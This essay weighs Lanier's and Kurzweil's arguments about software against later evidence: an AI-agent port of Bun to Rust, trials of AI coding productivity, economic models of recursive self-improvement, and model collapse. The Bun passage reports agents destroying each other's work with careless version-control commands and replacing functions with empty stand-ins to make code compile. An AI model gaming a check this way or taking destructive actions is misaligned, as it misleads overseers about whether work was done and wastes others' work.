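He began with reliability, saying that complex software already landed aircraft and monitored patients in critical care with very few breakdowns. He knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. These examples refute the idea that every large program is fragile, but they are weaker evidence against Lanier's claim that software could not be both reliable and easy to modify except approximately and at great expense. The task of landing an aircraft changes little from year to year, and developers can spend years testing the software.

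Kurzweil told anyone who missed the responsive computers of the past to try working on one. He said programs kept users waiting because users always wanted more functions, and that the delays would soon vanish if users stopped asking for more. This is correct for a fixed task. A job that took an hour at the start of the table above would have taken less than a minute nine years later if the number of files had stayed the same.

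Kurzweil's best example of progress was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech and needed three hours of training from its user. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, could handle continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. Lanier had already granted that speech recognition was an exception, and Kurzweil did not say how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from faster chips.

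Kurzweil also estimated that the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years. Citing forty years' experience, he said that three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If a few months means three, the labour fell from 144 person-months to about 10, so productivity doubled about every six and a half years. That agrees with his estimate, although both figures come from his memory of his own teams.

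Kurzweil concedes a lot to Lanier with this estimate. He put the doubling time for the price-performance of processors at about one year. At those rates, thirty years would make programmers 32 times as productive and improve the price-performance of processors about a billionfold. Both improvements are exponential, as Kurzweil insisted, but anything that needs programmers and processors in proportion would advance only as fast as programmers' productivity.

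His remaining argument was that intelligent software need not be written by hand. In his own field, pattern recognition, developers used self-organizing methods such as neural networks, which could behave in subtle and complex ways that their designers did not predict. These methods let a system become more complex without the brittleness of explicit logical rules. He did not consider them an easy short cut, and expected the main guidance to come from copying the brain's methods.

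### What learned neural networks changed

Later events bore out the argument about self-organizing methods. Today's models get their abilities from training, and much of their improvement has come from training larger networks on more text with more compute. Faster and cheaper chips therefore did lead to software that was better in kind, once people had a method for turning compute into ability. This is the most important exception to Lanier's argument. Finding that method was the sort of intellectual achievement his conclusion allowed for, though Kurzweil had at least named the right family of methods in advance.

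Kurzweil was less accurate about genetic algorithms, the evolutionary approach that had disappointed Lanier. He included them in his list of self-organizing methods, but they did not become the basis of today's models. Lanier wrote that he loved Darwin but would not count on him to write code, and that judgement has held up. The software that nobody writes by hand came from training, which corrects measured errors rather than relying on random changes to succeed.

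A learned network also fails differently from a conventional program. If a request contains a spelling mistake, the network usually still produces a sensible answer, whereas a conventional program might stop. But the network can produce a fluent wrong answer with no error message, which may be harder to catch than a crash.

AI models still run on conventional software, including operating systems and chip-control programs that people wrote line by line, and AI agents mainly produce more code of the same brittle kind. The remaining question from Lanier's objection is whether models can make that code easier to write and change.

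### Replacing old code

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used AI agents in May 2026 to translate Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code, from Zig into Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release most memory by hand. Bun's developers kept making mistakes with this, which caused leaks and crashes. In Rust, many of the same mistakes prevent a program from compiling.

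This was lock-in of the kind Lanier had in mind. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, with no time for other repairs, and said his team would never have done it. With a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the work took 11 days. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate each Zig pattern into Rust, and tried the method on three files. Then up to 64 copies of the model worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. One copy translated each piece of code and two others looked for faults. The reviewing copies saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume that the code was wrong. At first none of it worked. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and the failing tests, until Bun's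 entire test suite passed on all six kinds of machine it supports.

Sumner watched the process for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions whenever the agents caused problems. Early on, some copies wiped out the work of others with careless version-control commands. When told to get the code to compile, the agents replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins.

The translation introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. Most came from lines that look the same in both languages but do different things. For example, one line of Zig ran an operation and checked its result. Rust leaves debugging checks out of the finished product, so the equivalent Rust line was removed, along with the operation inside it. Pages then stopped reloading properly in some projects, although the developers' own test builds worked.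 The software was still brittle, but finding and repairing the breaks had become much easier. Sumner also lists 128 old bugs that the new version fixes. In one test, after building a project 2,000 times, the old version used 6,745 megabytes of memory and the new one used 609.

This case warrants caution. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, the estimate of a year's work is his own, and there was no comparison group. Most importantly, Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, written in a language that did not depend on Zig or Rust. The agents therefore had an exact definition of success before they started, which developers of much old software lack. The agents were also trying to preserve what Bun does, which is easier to check than a new design.

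Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, provided some outside confirmation. In July, Willison (2026) examined his copy of Claude Code, the program developers use to run Claude as an agent, and found the names of 563 Rust source files from the new Bun. The port was in wide use through Claude Code, although Bun had released it to other developers only as a preview.

This comes close to the scenario that Lanier thought impossible, because Claude Code runs on Bun. A neural network had quickly rewritten a layer of software beneath itself, without changing what that layer does. Claude Code started about 10 percent faster on Linux, but otherwise, according to Sumner, "barely anyone noticed".

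The engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison (2026) quotes, concluded that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly do not. That seems fair for a project with Bun's tests. But users also come to depend on a program's behaviour, including its oddities. For example, the old Bun silently ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files. The Rust version crashed on those files until the team changed it to ignore the byte too.

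### Does faster coding produce more software?

One successful translation can't show how much AI helps with ordinary programming. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a randomized trial in early 2025. The abstract, reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, describes 16 experienced developers who completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects, with which they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI tools.

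Tasks took 19 percent longer with the tools (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Random assignment makes this the strongest of these designs for establishing cause and effect. However, the sample was small, and the tools are now far out of date. The developers also knew their code unusually well, so they had less to gain from an assistant without that knowledge.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks with AI took an estimated 18 percent less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new ones (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero change.

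The later numbers probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks AI is more likely to speed developers up now than in early 2025, but calls the data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

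People's own estimates are much larger. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered the organization's earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows developers for longer, at a single medium-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's technology chief set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a bundle of changes that a developer submits for review before it joins the main code. The researchers examined 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. They compared each developer's monthly output before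 and after that developer started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

Average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. After allowing for everything that affected the whole company in a given month, He and colleagues gave a more cautious estimate of 1.46 times. Most of the gain built up over months of use. The added requests were larger than before, so developers had not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target.

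Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Lanier's account of lock-in would predict this difference, and it fits METR's first result, which also came from mature projects. The newer code also used more modern languages, so age may not be the whole explanation.

Reviewing was the other difficulty. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Changes were not reversed more often, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would miss defects that take years to cause trouble.

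He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound for the industry because this company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. Developers also chose when to start using the tools. Two stricter statistical methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 percent at adoption, neither significant at the usual 5 percent level. Counting pull requests also does not measure how useful the changes were.

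Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked at what happens further along. They combined public records from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, with Microsoft's data on who used which AI tools. They matched each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The estimated effects of using autocomplete and both generations of coding agents together were:

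| What they counted | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,600% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 30% |

The gains shrink at every stage towards a finished product. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human work such as reviewing and launching, which AI had not sped up as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows, which means it is very hard to replace one with the other.

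A simplified version of their model shows how severe the limit can be. Let X be the amount of code and H the human effort that turns it into a product, both starting at 1. If the two have equal weight, which is an assumption for the sake of the example, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½X<sup>−3</sup> + ½H<sup>−3</sup>)<sup>−1/3</sup>

Doubling the code while human effort stays at 1 raises output by 21 percent, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent. Raising output much further requires speeding up the human part or handing it to machines as well.

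People may not even have used the extra releases. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found more new applications but no increase in total use in the first three months after launch. Their study is observational and measures quality only indirectly, through signs such as ratings and downloads. It also leaves out software that companies write for themselves.

Lanier's idea of "messy" scaling describes these results better than his claims about brittleness do. Models have sped up the writing of code far more than the work around it, much as the disks in his example outgrew their connections. This suggests that human limits matter more than he supposed, but it is unclear how much difficulty would remain if machines did the reviewing too. The answer may differ for software that AI companies use in their own research. That software needs no outside customers, so the failure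 of new apps to find an audience hardly matters, but a person or a machine still has to check that an experiment ran correctly before the next model depends on it.

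## Whether each improvement makes the next one harder

People or machines improving AI will probably make the easy improvements first. Progress would then slow unless research effort kept growing. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves raised this objection against Kurzweil in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near*, calling it the "complexity brake".

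AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, summarises Allen and Greaves's argument in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. The argument starts from the need for software as well as hardware. The summary lists three ways to get software with human-level intelligence: understand the brain in scientific detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because it would take a massive acceleration of science, and they saw the opposite trend in neuroscience. In a passage reprinted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", since closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons.

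Kurzweil (2011) argued in *Kurzweil responds* that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen and Greaves suggested, because its design comes from the genome, which takes up about 800 million bytes and compresses to about 50 million. This is a weak reply because the genome directs the growth of a brain and does not describe the finished one, and a short set of rules can have results that are very hard to work out.

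His evidence about software was better. One production-planning problem would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Algorithms alone therefore doubled the speed 15 times in 15 years. But this is a single problem, and the figures don't show how much more research went into the later doublings than the earlier ones.

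AI developers ended up taking the third route. They built language models by training networks on text, without first needing a detailed understanding of the brain, so the complexity brake on neuroscience did not stop AI. AI research might still have a complexity brake of its own.

### The cost of keeping up with Moore's law

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured how much progress various fields made per researcher. In their best-known case, computer chips, manufacturers had kept up with Moore's law, but by the 2010s this took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated the number of researchers from companies' spending and the wages of skilled workers. They also found that research productivity had fallen in agriculture and medicine.

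This result is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it looks, though people often cite it for that purpose. An 18-fold increase is a little over four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. Chip research became much harder but still yielded very large gains. If chips had done the research themselves, and doubling the transistors had doubled the research, progress would have sped up.

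An intelligence explosion could still happen even if each improvement makes the next one harder, but the researchers would have to improve faster than the problems get harder. In chip design, the researchers were human and could not improve that fast.

### Thorstad's five arguments

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses the finding about ideas as one of five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate for long. He first argues that acceleration that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people would be extraordinary, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. This is right about the full hypothesis, but a much shorter burst of acceleration would need less evidence and could still make machines far more intelligent than people.

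His second argument is that good ideas become harder to find. As the arithmetic for chips shows, we also need to know how fast research productivity falls compared with how fast the results improve.

Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. Progress depends on whichever essential part is hardest to improve. If half the time in a project goes on experiments that nobody can speed up, even infinitely fast thinking will only double the pace. Researchers might get around this by redesigning the project to need fewer experiments. How far they can do so is an empirical question, which economists have tried to answer for AI.

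Resources also constrain improvement, because computers need energy and capital, and manufacturers cannot shrink transistors forever. These constraints limit hardware more than software, since a better algorithm gets more out of existing chips. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so physics does not require intelligence to use as much power as a data centre, but an efficient design may still be hard to find.

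Finally, Thorstad argues that performance rises slowly as resources accumulate. In fields such as chess and weather forecasting, equal steps in performance have taken exponentially more computing power. This argument depends on the scale used to measure performance, a problem Chalmers admitted in his own argument. In chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Equal steps in rating therefore multiply the odds by equal amounts, so someone who measured skill by the odds would call the same progress exponential.

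These arguments give good reasons to expect resistance, but they don't establish that it is strong enough, because none of them includes a number we could compare with a threshold.

### Returns to research

Economists measure the returns to research with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do, and cumulative effort is all the research done so far. In the chip example, with transistors in place of software efficiency, r was about 5.

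Suppose AI systems do all the research and the stock of chips stays fixed. When cumulative effort doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2<sup>r</sup>, so the same chips can run 2<sup>r</sup> times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the last, but the work goes 2<sup>r</sup> times as fast, so it takes 2/2<sup>r</sup>, or 2<sup>1−r</sup>, times as long.

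If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. Above 1 the doublings get shorter, and below 1 they get longer. With a first doubling of 12 months, this gives:

| Doubling of cumulative research effort | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 14.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 18.2 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
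| Fourth | 22.4 months | 12 months | 7.9 months |
| Software efficiency after five years | 6 times | 32 times | 520 times |

When r is 1.2, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.7 years. This is hyperbolic growth, where the exponent in the earlier growth formula is above 1. No real process would get that far, but after five years the efficiency is already about 85 times as high as when r is 0.7. The calculation also assumes that r never changes, which would be surprising over such a range.

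Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r for AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organization Forethought. Their best data came from computer vision. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, had compared the growth of research effort with the fall in the computing needed to recognise images equally well, which gave an r of about 1.4. In a companion paper the same year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

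At the lower end of that range, progress fades quickly, and at the upper end it explodes within a few doublings, so the estimate does little to settle which will happen. The estimate also credits all past progress to the growing number of researchers, but their compute for experiments grew too. If some of the progress came from the extra compute, the estimate is too high for a process in which compute stays fixed.

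The threshold also assumes that people no longer do any of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers the period before that, with a model in which better technology lets a unit of compute do more AI research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks are complements, so a lot of one cannot make up for a shortage of another, and the remaining human tasks can limit overall progress. The model also includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter for duplicated work. If this parameter is 0.5, doubling the number of parallel researchers raises the speed of progress by only 41 percent, which matters when the extra researchers are copies of the same program.

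### When experiments are the scarce input

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests in AI take compute. If faster thinking can't replace experiments, a fixed stock of chips will limit progress no matter how many AI systems doing research run on it.

Let L be research labour, human or artificial, and K the compute for experiments, both starting at 1. Let σ be the elasticity of substitution between them, which was 0.25 in the earlier example of code and human effort. With equal weights,

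research effort = (½L<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + ½K<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

If σ is 0.5, this simplifies to 2/(1/L + 1/K). The term 1/L disappears as labour grows, and while K stays at 1 the total can never exceed 2. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of L × K. With K still at 1, research effort is:

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
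| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the first column, a hundred times the labour gives almost everything that unlimited labour could, which is one doubling of research effort.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this to self-improvement, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that hardware is fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion happens whenever r exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, extra AI researchers eventually add nothing. An explosion would then require each improvement to make the next so much easier that a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, and the history of chips is evidence against it.

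Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from what AI companies buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have bought far more compute per employee. The data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They found an elasticity of 2.58, so when wages rose by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by about 2.6 percent. This suggests that a shortage of compute would not stop an explosion.

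Whitfill and Wu then tried assuming that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's biggest models, because a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. Those experiments have become more expensive as the models have grown, and under this assumption the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

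So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. Whitfill and Wu do not claim to know which version is right. The first has better data behind it, but if it were correct, allowing for the size of the biggest models should not have changed the result, and it changed it enormously. Against the second version, people can often extrapolate from small experiments. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the same chips allow a thousand times as many tests. In the model, a constant advantage like this would not change the conditions for an intelligence explosion, though AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating might.

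The data are also rough. No company published its research compute, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research used a third as much compute as training at every company in every year. This in effect fixes the number of large experiments, which the second version needs to measure, and they warn that the second version's result could be "badly wrong". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and only 10 percent on final training runs. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training, not a third as much, though the definitions may differ.

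Even the first version's estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, it dropped from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but the drop takes the estimate below the threshold, though only by about one standard error.

A σ just below 1 limits growth only weakly, however. With equal weights, unlimited labour can raise research effort by at most a factor of 2<sup>σ/(1−σ)</sup>, which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and about 270 when it is 0.89. A ceiling 270 times above the present level would rule out infinite growth but little else. In practice, whether σ is close to 1 or close to 0 matters more than whether it is above or below 1.

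### Algorithms that need large computers

Compute may limit progress in another way, if better algorithms deliver their full gains only on large machines. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for this gain piece by piece in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

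They started with a small Transformer, the network design used in today's language models. They swapped out its modern components, such as the method for adjusting weights during training, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, plus the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly did the same job and each was worth less when combined with the others. Adding published estimates for innovations they had not tested brought the total to less than 100, far short of 22,000.

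Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain in the effect of scale. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extended this trend to the compute used for a typical notable model in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. Measured in doublings, 88 percent of that gain came from two changes that are worth more at larger scale: the switch to Transformers, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

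For small models, then, algorithms improved slowly. At the scale of the experiments, the gain since 2012 may be only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would give in ten years. If AI researchers had to work with a fixed stock of chips, they could not count on gains like those of the past, and estimates of r from past data would be too high.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights and present-day models have billions. The result is also sensitive to how LSTMs would have performed at sizes that almost nobody trained. Gundlach and colleagues did not test changes to the training text, and their study stops at 2023, so it leaves out training on tasks with checkable results, which has since become much more important.

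Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but suggest another explanation. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on more chips and had little reason to look for ones that get the most out of a fixed supply. AI researchers who were short of compute would have a reason to look for such algorithms, and might find some. Academic laboratories, which have always been short of compute, already look for them to some extent.

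### A test of whether the loop sustains itself

In the same paper, Cunningham and colleagues combine these pieces into a condition that can be tested against data. They ask whether AI could speed up its own progress with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers and chips. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It can be temporary, and it is a weaker requirement than an intelligence explosion, which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

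In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

returns to research × gain in research effort from greater capability × gain in capability from greater efficiency > 1

When growth is steady, the first quantity, r, equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency has tripled every year. They assume the same for research effort, because staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold. The two growth rates are then equal, so r is 1.

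For the third quantity they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. Across past models, the score has risen by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. They assume that an algorithm which halves the compute a model needs raises the score as much as doubling the compute would. Gaining one more ECI point therefore requires about 15 percent (1/6.5) more efficiency and, if r equals 1, about 15 percent more research effort.

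No good measurement of the second quantity exists, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Each additional ECI point would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to the newer model would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 percent.

The actual gain seems to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have required nearly a twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but appears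 to be getting stronger.

They think four times is very likely an overestimate, and the figure covers people's work but not the experiments. They cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity adds only about 3 percent per ECI point, far below the threshold.

Other choices have the opposite effect. The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and models probably added more to research towards the end than at the beginning. If, for illustration, the last doubling of productivity came from the last four points, the gain would be about 17 percent a point, which is above the threshold. We can't tell from an average whether this has happened.

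The threshold itself moves a great deal with the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5 times a year, which comes from the small-scale results of Gundlach and colleagues, to 10 times a year for training as a whole. If research effort still triples every year and nothing else changes, their condition gives:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point |
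|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 percent per point would be enough. The finding that the loop falls short therefore depends on which published growth rate one believes, and on what Anthropic's staff think about their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues fairly call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. In much of the paper, they ask companies to publish the missing numbers, including how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models.

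Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process free would halve the total cost, and then progress would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, so progress in those areas could speed up without much improving abilities that are hard to test.

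They also report an experiment by METR that looks very much like a complexity brake. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a small language model and compared their spending with the cost of human work, which it put at about $2,500 per 1 percent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress had almost levelled off by the time a run had cost a few thousand dollars, while further spending on people kept producing speedups for longer. The agents' result comes from a single run on one task, and a more capable model might level off later.

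This analysis assumes a fixed number of chips. In practice, more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips, and those make the next models more capable. In the model, this feedback loop adds to the software loop, so AI progress could keep accelerating even if software alone could not sustain it. This acceleration would be slower, because it requires building data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

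## Whether AI can improve without new material from people

Building a better model takes researchers, chips and training data, and so far most of that data has been text, pictures and code made by people. If models can improve only while people keep supplying new material, machines can't keep improving on their own, however good they become at research. Lanier suggests this in his later writing, though he rarely states it outright.

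### Lanier's argument that AI is people

Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, used machine translation as an example of AI that depends on new material from people. For about three decades, researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using little more than two dictionaries. In the 1990s, researchers at IBM and elsewhere collected a huge number of real translations and had a program match phrases in a new document with phrases in the collection. Lanier was delighted with the results, but objected to companies presenting the service as a freestanding intelligence when it relied on millions of translators, whom nobody paid for their examples. Translators were losing work to the service, yet the companies still had to gather new examples of translation every day because news and slang change.

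Lanier extended this to large language models in *There Is No A.I.*, his 2023 essay in The New Yorker. He described GPT-4 as something like a version of Wikipedia with much more data, mashed together using statistics, and called such models a form of social collaboration. Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI all wrong* (2026) reports an April lecture in which he still called AI "a collaboration of humans". Boran (2026), in *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, reports that he made similar remarks on the podcast StarTalk, saying that data comes from people and their work, not from angels.

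Lanier's claim is about credit and description. He thinks that the people whose work went into a model deserve recognition, and that we will manage the technology better if we see it as their joint product. This does not imply that a model cut off from people would stop improving. A mathematician who learned nearly everything from other people may still prove a theorem that none of them knew.

Lanier treats the description as a choice. In the 2023 essay he tells colleagues who await a deeper intelligence that nobody can be sure and that we can classify the software in different ways, but he does not tell them they are wrong. The neuroscientist David Eagleman (2025) pressed him on this in a podcast, *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?*, asking why credit should stop at the poet when a poet is also a vessel for a whole culture. Lanier answered that we have to treat people as sources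 "on faith", because technology only makes sense if it serves somebody. That may be a good reason to describe AI as he does, but it is not evidence about what AI will be able to do.

Lanier comes closest to the prediction when he writes in the 2023 essay that models are "only as good as their inputs". He says a model can write an essay more easily than it can build an interactive virtual world because there are very few virtual worlds to learn from. He thinks only a system that rewards people for making such things can extend models into new areas. He also told UnHerd in 2023 that models do not represent ideas and can only mash up what people have made.

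The 2014 essay has a related argument about programs that recommend films or books. If most users formed their tastes by following earlier recommendations, even an ideal program gets too little new data to learn anything meaningful, and it ends up measuring which of its own manipulations work.

Lanier's more recent remarks are milder. He told Eagleman that believers in the singularity assume today's AI can create the AI of the future, as if later generations of people would have nothing to add. He objected that this might not be the future he wants. At Brown he granted that AI could lead to new scientific theories. He says that AI depends on people for particular kinds of material, but he does not claim that it could never improve without them.

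The translation example doesn't support such a law either. A program that received no new translations after 2014 would not know later slang, but it would still translate the language of 2014 just as well. Minsky's superintelligent robots would also need new information about the world, and they could get it by reading what people write or by pointing a camera at the street.

### What happens when models learn from models

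Developers gather training text from the web, where language models now write some of the text. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues report that carelessly training new models on generated text causes irreversible defects, because the rare cases in the tails of the original distribution disappear. They call this model collapse.

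Suppose one word in every hundred of the original text is "heron". A program picks 100 words at random and writes new text with the same word frequencies as its sample. The next program does the same with that new text, and so on. Luck could make "heron" more common for a while, but the chance that the first sample doesn't contain it at all is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37 percent. If that happens, the first program never writes the word, and no later program can bring it back.

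Something similar happens to quantities. Suppose a program draws ten values from a bell curve with a variance of 1. (Variance is a measure of spread, the average squared distance from the mean.) The program uses the mean and variance of these values to define a new bell curve, from which the next program draws ten values, and so on. Ten values lie closer to their own mean than to the true one, so their variance is on average nine tenths of the variance of the curve they came from. After t generations the expected variance is 0.9<sup>t</sup>. With 1,000 values it would be 0.999<sup>t</sup>, so a larger sample slows the collapse but does not prevent it.

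Now suppose that each generation adds its ten values to a collection that still contains the original ten, and the next program uses the whole collection. At generation t the expected variance then falls only by a factor of 1 − 1/(10t²). These losses shrink so quickly that the expected variance never drops below about 0.84. The table also shows a case in between, where each generation throws away all earlier values but draws ten more than the last one did:

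| Generation | Ten new values each time | New values only, but ten more each time | All values so far, including the original ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

A growing supply of generated data slows the loss, but keeping the original data stops it almost completely.

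Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found much the same pattern in neural networks. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Each model then generated a collection of the same size, and a fresh model learned either from the new stories alone or from all the stories so far, including the originals. When new stories replaced old ones, each generation predicted unseen stories less well. After eight rounds, a model with 125 million weights wrote about "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, the prediction error stayed level or fell. In a third test, the collection grew but contained only generated stories, and the models still got worse, though more slowly.

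Gerstgrasser and colleagues got similar results with a model that predicts the shapes of molecules. Pictures of faces were a partial exception, because the error still rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared even when the pictures accumulated. They also mention an earlier experiment, with a different network and much less data, in which image quality fell fast even though the data accumulated. Keeping the original data therefore avoids most of the damage, but perhaps not in every kind of model.

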